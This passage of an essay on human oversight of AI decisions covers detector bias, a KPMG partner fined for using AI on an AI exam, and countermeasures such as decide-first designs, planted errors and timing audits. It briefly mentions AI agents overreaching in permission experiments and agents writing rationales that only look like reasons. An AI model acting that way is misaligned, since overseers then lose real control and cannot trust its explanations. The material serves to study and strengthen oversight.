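The disagreement is over whether finding the words is part of the thinking. Wraith and colleagues value written reflection partly because people learn from an event while writing about it. Wonkhe's focus groups offer some support for this. Students usually remembered the main argument of work they had submitted, but were less sure of the reasoning that linked it to the evidence. This was also true of student work before AI. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of research in dental education,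 found no study that measured how AI help affects students' ability to reflect. For now, the argument for language help is strongest when students first write down their own reasoning.

Markers can't see whether students did their own thinking, and they suspect some students more than others. Ansari cites a study in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers, but almost none by native speakers. Today's best detectors make far fewer mistakes than those early ones, but human readers have a similar bias. Wraith's clinicians often took spelling mistakes as a sign of a student and perfect grammar as a sign of AI. A student who has a model correct their English therefore removes the mistakes that would have made the work look like their own.

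The confusion also harms some students who haven't used AI. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* summarizes interviews with 58 students and 12 teachers, in which some students reported being penalized for work they had written entirely themselves. One student in Wonkhe's focus groups couldn't find out whether the rules allowed AI transcription, so they left the material out of their dissertation and missed a distinction as a result.

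Students also differ in how well they can defend themselves. In an appendix to its study, Wonkhe (2026) reports that privately educated students were more likely to have pushed the boundaries and much more confident about defending what they had done. The finding doesn't show how accusations against them turned out. Universities could find out which students are worst affected by publishing how many they accuse and how many they clear, broken down by first language, disability and type of school.

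### A compulsory course on AI at KPMG

Employers also use tests to show that their staff can work competently with AI. In July 2025, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG Australia took a compulsory course on using AI. The partner, a registered company auditor, uploaded a reference manual that the course materials recommended downloading to an AI tool to answer an exam question. The firm's monitoring software detected this in August. KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 and made them retake the test, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

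HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that the firm had found 28 cases of AI-related misconduct that financial year, after introducing new monitoring tools in 2024. The count includes only detected cases, and the firm would probably have missed anyone who used a personal phone.

KPMG's tests were already unreliable before ChatGPT. Ho reports in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* that the American audit regulator fined KPMG Australia $450,000 in 2021 because its auditors had cheated on internal training tests. Language models have made such cheating easier, since one person can now do it in seconds without anyone else's help.

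The partner's offense may seem minor, since the course let people consult the manual and having a model search it is not very different from searching it by hand. The greater problem is that if a model can answer the questions from the manual, the test mainly checks whether someone can find information in it. An organization that has to show its overseers are competent is likely to point to certificates from tests like this, and some will belong to people who had AI answer the questions about how to supervise AI.

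Even an honestly earned certificate is weak evidence of how well someone checks a model's work. The doctors who missed errors in Biro's simulation were all qualified, and a written test on the limitations of AI would probably not have shown which of them would miss the most.

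## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

A certificate shows at most what an overseer knew on the day of the test. Most other remedies apply to individual decisions and are meant either to make the overseer think about a case or to check afterwards whether anyone did.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

One way to protect an overseer's judgment is to record it before the AI can influence it. The overseer reads the case and enters a decision before the software shows its recommendation. The overseer may then change the decision, but both versions stay on file.

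Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The analysis covered 199 people.

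| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people reject bad advice, but people working without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so participants probably rejected some good advice too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also found these designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only those who enjoy demanding thinking clearly benefited.

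Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted wrong advice. The AI's estimate also influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. These results suggest that people who have already made a sound judgment can still abandon it after seeing AI advice, though the study didn't test committing first, since it had no comparison group and the gap between estimates was long.

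An overseer can evade the requirement by asking a private chatbot for the first answer. If that chatbot resembles the official system, the two will often agree, and the file will appear to contain an independent human judgment that confirms the AI's.

The main drawback is time, because the overseer has to work through every case in full. An institution could hide the advice in a random tenth of cases and compare the results. If an overseer agrees with the AI in 85% of those cases and in 99% of the rest, seeing the advice probably accounts for most of the difference.

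### AI comments on reviews that people have already written

In 2025, ICLR tried a gentler version of this order of work, in which reviewers wrote and submitted their reviews before an AI system suggested improvements. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports the randomized trial, which covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers.

The system waited an hour after a reviewer posted a review. Five instances of a Claude model then drafted, merged, checked and formatted comments on the review. They looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. The system did not have access to the reviewer's scores, and its designers did not want it to contribute new ideas. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could read the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

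Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who revised added an average of 80 words. The comments did not significantly change average scores, and papers with at least one review selected for comments were accepted about as often as the others (32.3% versus 30.8%, a difference that chance could explain). Processing each review cost about 50 cents.

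Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the sample included only reviews whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The revised reviews were probably also longer, and length alone can raise a rating.

Two of the published examples show how reviewers can start delegating again. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions, and the reviewer added both word for word. Another had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. When the system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question may have been a real concern, or a way to avoid withdrawing the original one.

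The design also can't ensure that a person wrote the original review. AI-written reviews were already common at ICLR 2025, so the system was probably often commenting on a review written by another model. But reviewers who had written their own got help without being given a verdict.

### Questioning the overseer in person

Someone who has judged a case should be able to discuss it without the written justification at hand, so one countermeasure is to question them. This worked in the humanities grants case, where the agency's acting chairman couldn't explain the choices made in his name, and it helped Judge Failla test Feldman's account of his letter. But in both cases the questioners had documents to work from and strong reasons to be suspicious. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how often an honest overseer would fail the same questions.

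A questioner can test whether an overseer considered a case by asking whether the decision would have been different if a particular fact had changed. This is a better test than asking the overseer to repeat the written reasons, which anyone can memorize. For example, if an official refused a grant because the budget was unrealistic, the questioner could ask whether halving the budget would have changed the decision, and whether changing the project's title would have. An official who had considered the case should be able to explain why the budget change matters and the title change doesn't.

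There is only time to ask about a small sample of decisions. Five ten-minute interviews a day occupy both the overseer and the questioner for 50 minutes. If the overseer delegates one decision in ten, five random interviews have a 41% chance of covering at least one delegated decision, and 25 interviews over a week have a 93% chance. The questioner may still fail to recognize that the decision was delegated.

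Overseers can prepare for an interview by studying the model's text, and if the interview is remote they can consult a chatbot on another screen. Interviews also favor confident speakers and people working in their first language. Interviews need to take place within a day or two of the decision, since an honest overseer who handles many cases will soon forget the details.

### Planted errors

An institution can directly measure how well reviewers check cases by inserting some with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes this for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The tester intercepts a proposed action, replaces it with one that is materially wrong, and blocks it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

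Tests of this kind have produced some worrying results. In Biro's simulation, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty message. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to approve an AI agent's actions as it worked. They approved 96 (40%) of the 238 requests in which the agent was overreaching.

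Planted errors can also test the written reasons. The tester leaves the AI's recommendation correct but puts a false statement in its explanation, such as a quotation that isn't in the file. If the overseer's signed reasons repeat the quotation, the overseer didn't check it. The hidden phrases at ICML didn't test for this kind of checking, since they revealed only that a model had contributed to a review.

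A reliable score requires many planted errors. If an overseer catches 14 out of 20, or 70%, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. However, at ten minutes a case, an overseer would need nearly 17 hours to review 100 planted cases, so measuring a whole team is more practical than ranking its members.

The planted errors also need to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or overseers will learn to spot the test cases and check the others less carefully. An overseer may use a second model to look for the errors. If it finds them, the institution learns that its process catches errors, which may be all it needs, but it still doesn't know whether a person judged the cases.

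### What 72 seconds per case proves

Most approval systems already record when someone clicks to approve a case. If the records show that an overseer approved 400 cases in an eight-hour day, each case received at most 72 seconds on average.

Whether that is enough depends on how long the cases take to read. The table is based on the assumption that the overseer read none of the files on another day.

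| Minimum time to read a case | Most cases the overseer could have read | Fewest approved unread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 400 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 304 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 352 |
| 49 minutes | 9 | 391 |

The last row uses the average time asylum caseworkers with AI summaries took to review a transcript in the Home Office's pilot. For files like those, the timing alone proves that the overseer approved nearly all of them without reading them in full, however good the recorded reasons look.

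An average of 72 seconds per record proves very little when the records are short. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one person screened 1,131 records for a literature review in 1,176 minutes, or about 62 seconds each. The same average can also result from a sensible division of effort. An overseer who spent 10 seconds on each of 380 routine cases would have had nearly 21 minutes for each of the other 20.

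Slow approvals don't prove that a reviewer thought about the change either. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where engineers approved a median of only 6.5 code changes per reviewer per day, a pace no timing audit would flag. Yet one engineer had AI agents read the code line by line and run the tests. The engineer rechecked the agents' findings and kept control of the final wording and the decision to block a change. This may be a good way to review code, but an auditor couldn't tell from the approval times who did what.

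#### Counting how often overseers disagree

Auditors can also count how often an overseer overrules the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is too strong, because even a careful overseer may overrule nothing if the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a careful overseer reviews 400 cases and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, we should expect about 10 overrulings, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 25,000. If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the chance of seeing none is 37%.

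*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate of disagreement isn't necessarily good. Auditors therefore also need to read some of the cases. If managers turn the rate into a target, overseers can meet it by overruling a few sound recommendations.

Trends are often more useful than a single figure. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. A fall that large gives managers good reason to test reviewers with planted errors, although reviewers may read code without commenting on it. These audits take little extra work because the data already exist, but staff may reasonably resent being timed so closely.

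### Saved drafts and approved models

If an institution keeps the prompt and the model's first draft, an auditor can see what the overseer asked for and what they changed. Fox's prompt was some of the most revealing evidence in the humanities grants case. California now requires police agencies to keep the first draft of an AI-written report.

Auditors can measure how much of an AI draft remains in the final justification. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, with AI suggestions for at least one task. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. To allow for chance resemblance, the researchers also compared the suggestion with answers by people who had not seen it. An institution needs a similar baseline, because two people describing the same file will use many of the same words.

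The same study shows how easily people bypass a log. The instructions prohibited outside language models, but Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of the original 54 participants (13%) for using outside tools on a short paid task with little at stake.

An institution that provides an approved model which saves everything automatically doesn't have to rely on overseers to keep their own drafts. Such a model can also keep confidential files away from public services. The institution should record the exact version of the model, since an update may change its answers to the same prompt. Staff can still use other models on their own phones, and are more likely to if the approved one is slow or noticeably worse than those. The log is also a risk, because it gathers patients' details, applicants' histories and officials' half-formed thoughts in one place.

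### Disclosure and sign-off rules

Disclosure rules take little effort to introduce but are easy to evade, as the blank forms at King's Business School showed. They may also change less than their designers hope. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, some work carried the tag "(via Claude)". The engineer who relied on AI agents gave only 2 out of 5 for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a change, and added that knowing made no difference to the review.

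Other rules reserve the signature for people. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Its guidance on AI coding assistants prohibits AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution. A human contributor must review any AI-written code, add the line and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model.

Signing off in this way mainly certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under its license. Kernel developers vouch for a technical review with a different line, "Reviewed-by". The sign-off rule therefore does more to establish who is responsible for the code than to show that anyone understood it. An agent with access to a developer's account could also type the sign-off line.

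Oregon's state government takes a broader approach. Its *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a responsible person to confirm that an AI output is factually correct, appropriate for its use and something they are willing to stand behind. For low-risk internal work, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Checking a sample may be enough for repetitive jobs like converting scanned pages into text. The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", before releasing anything.

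| | Linux kernel | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| What the person confirms | The right to submit the code, and responsibility for it | That the output is correct, appropriate and something they stand behind |
| Record of AI use | A line naming the tool and model | A review log, if the agency thinks it appropriate |
| Sign of human review | A name on the contribution | Often an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket |

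Oregon does not require reviewers to write reasons in these cases, which spares them unnecessary writing. But a closed ticket is no evidence that anyone verified a date. The state requires more detailed review and specific safeguards for higher-risk uses, and these protections depend largely on whether agencies classify those uses correctly.

### Penalties for the signer

Penalties give people a reason to take their signature seriously. Besides fines, ICML has rejected reviewers' own papers, and courts have suspended lawyers. But institutions usually discover that someone delegated the writing to AI through an error such as an invented citation, so penalties encourage people to check for embarrassing mistakes more than to think for themselves.

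Countermeasures can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine a reviewer at a lender who handles about 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans. An eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. They argue that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and that the lender remains accountable for what the agent does. They say no court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between the reviewer and the lender.

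Timing records help show whether the employer or the overseer is at fault. If the employer assigned 400 files a day that each took ten minutes to review, the work required about 67 hours a day, and punishing the overseer would not fix that. If the overseer had ample time and pasted in a model's answer anyway, a personal penalty is much easier to defend.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing

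Many systems let an overseer agree with the AI in one click but require an explanation for overruling it, which makes agreeing easier, especially late in the day. Virginia's sentencing rules had a similar gap. Judges had to justify departures from the guidelines in writing, but they didn't have to give reasons for accepting or ignoring a recommendation to divert a low-risk offender.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose requiring overseers to document a reason when they agree with the AI, as well as when they disagree. Before language models, this would have made the two choices closer in effort. An overseer who had to explain why the AI was right would at least have had to look for a reason, and might have noticed that there was none.

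The rule largely defeats its own purpose when overseers can use a language model. The AI has usually explained its recommendation already, so an overseer who agrees can paste in that explanation, while one who disagrees must write an objection or ask a model for one. Agreeing is once again easier than disagreeing, and the file now contains what looks like independent support for the recommendation.

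The rule may even push honest overseers to delegate the writing. If each reason takes three minutes to write, 400 approvals take 20 hours. Someone with an eight-hour day has to use a model, copy a stock phrase or refuse the workload.

Lumbroso expects that an agent seeking approval will fill a rationale field with text that only looks like a rationale, and proposes testing the recorded reasons by changing the case. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a particular change would reverse the decision. The tester then gives the same model the original and changed cases, without the record, and compares the results with the prediction. For example, if the recorded reason for refusing a permit is that the site floods, moving the site to higher ground should change the result, but changing the applicant's name should not.

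This test can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model decides. But even a perfect result would show only that the model's reasons describe the model's decisions, not whether the person who signed them had thought about the permit. The test is harder to run on a person, who may remember the original case, though an institution could add a changed version to the queue without notice some weeks later.

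A more modest requirement would be for overseers to give written reasons in only a random sample of cases, with time to write them and questions afterward about what they wrote. For most approvals, the record would then include only the overseer's name and the time.

### Whether to drop written justifications and check outcomes

When any overseer can generate a plausible reason in seconds, an institution learns almost nothing from finding one in the file. It could stop collecting reasons and use the time to check whether the decisions were right. If writing reasons takes five minutes a case, 1,000 cases take about 83 hours. In that time, independent experts could decide 100 of those cases again from scratch, at 50 minutes each. If they found nine errors, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 16%, a rough estimate that the written reasons can't provide.

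Legal scholarship offers some support for this. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that as American government became more technical, courts increasingly checked its procedures and records as a substitute for checking whether its decisions were right. The requirements accumulated, and a recent revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change one number. Its preamble was 200 pages long, although the law requires only a "concise general statement" of the revision's basis and purpose.

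Caputo suggests that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could support many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo would also add a dossier on each AI system to the official record, and does not propose that agencies stop giving reasons for their decisions.

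Checking outcomes works best where someone can eventually establish the right answer, as with a misread X-ray or a miscalculated benefit. It is much harder for peer review, where experts disagree, or for a refused asylum claim, where officials may never learn what happened to the claimant. Experts who decide a case again may also make the same mistakes as the AI, particularly if they have seen its answer.

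The strongest objection comes from the people affected. Checking a sample of 100 cases gives an estimate of how many of the other 900 are wrong, but doesn't identify which ones. A woman whose claim was wrongly refused gains nothing from learning that the system is 91% accurate. She needs to know why it refused her so that she can point to page 31 of her transcript and show that the reason is false.

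The law often recognizes this need. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023, the federal consumer finance regulator advised that lenders were not excused from this duty because their model was too complex to explain. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, but the duty remains, as Darapaneni and colleagues note. In a case that Lumbroso cites, New Jersey's highest court held that "naked conclusions" do not satisfy a judge's duty to explain a ruling.

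The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of written reasons. An institution can stop treating written reasons as proof that an overseer read the file and still owe those reasons to the person it refused. A model may draft them, as long as they are the real grounds for the decision.

Appeals could then help check outcomes, since a claimant may notice an omission that an auditor would miss. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that some people don't know they can object and others are afraid to. It recommends also tracking how often objections succeed and having someone other than the first decision-maker re-examine the case. If that second person has the same model write the reply, the claimant has no better evidence of independent judgment than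 she had from the first decision.
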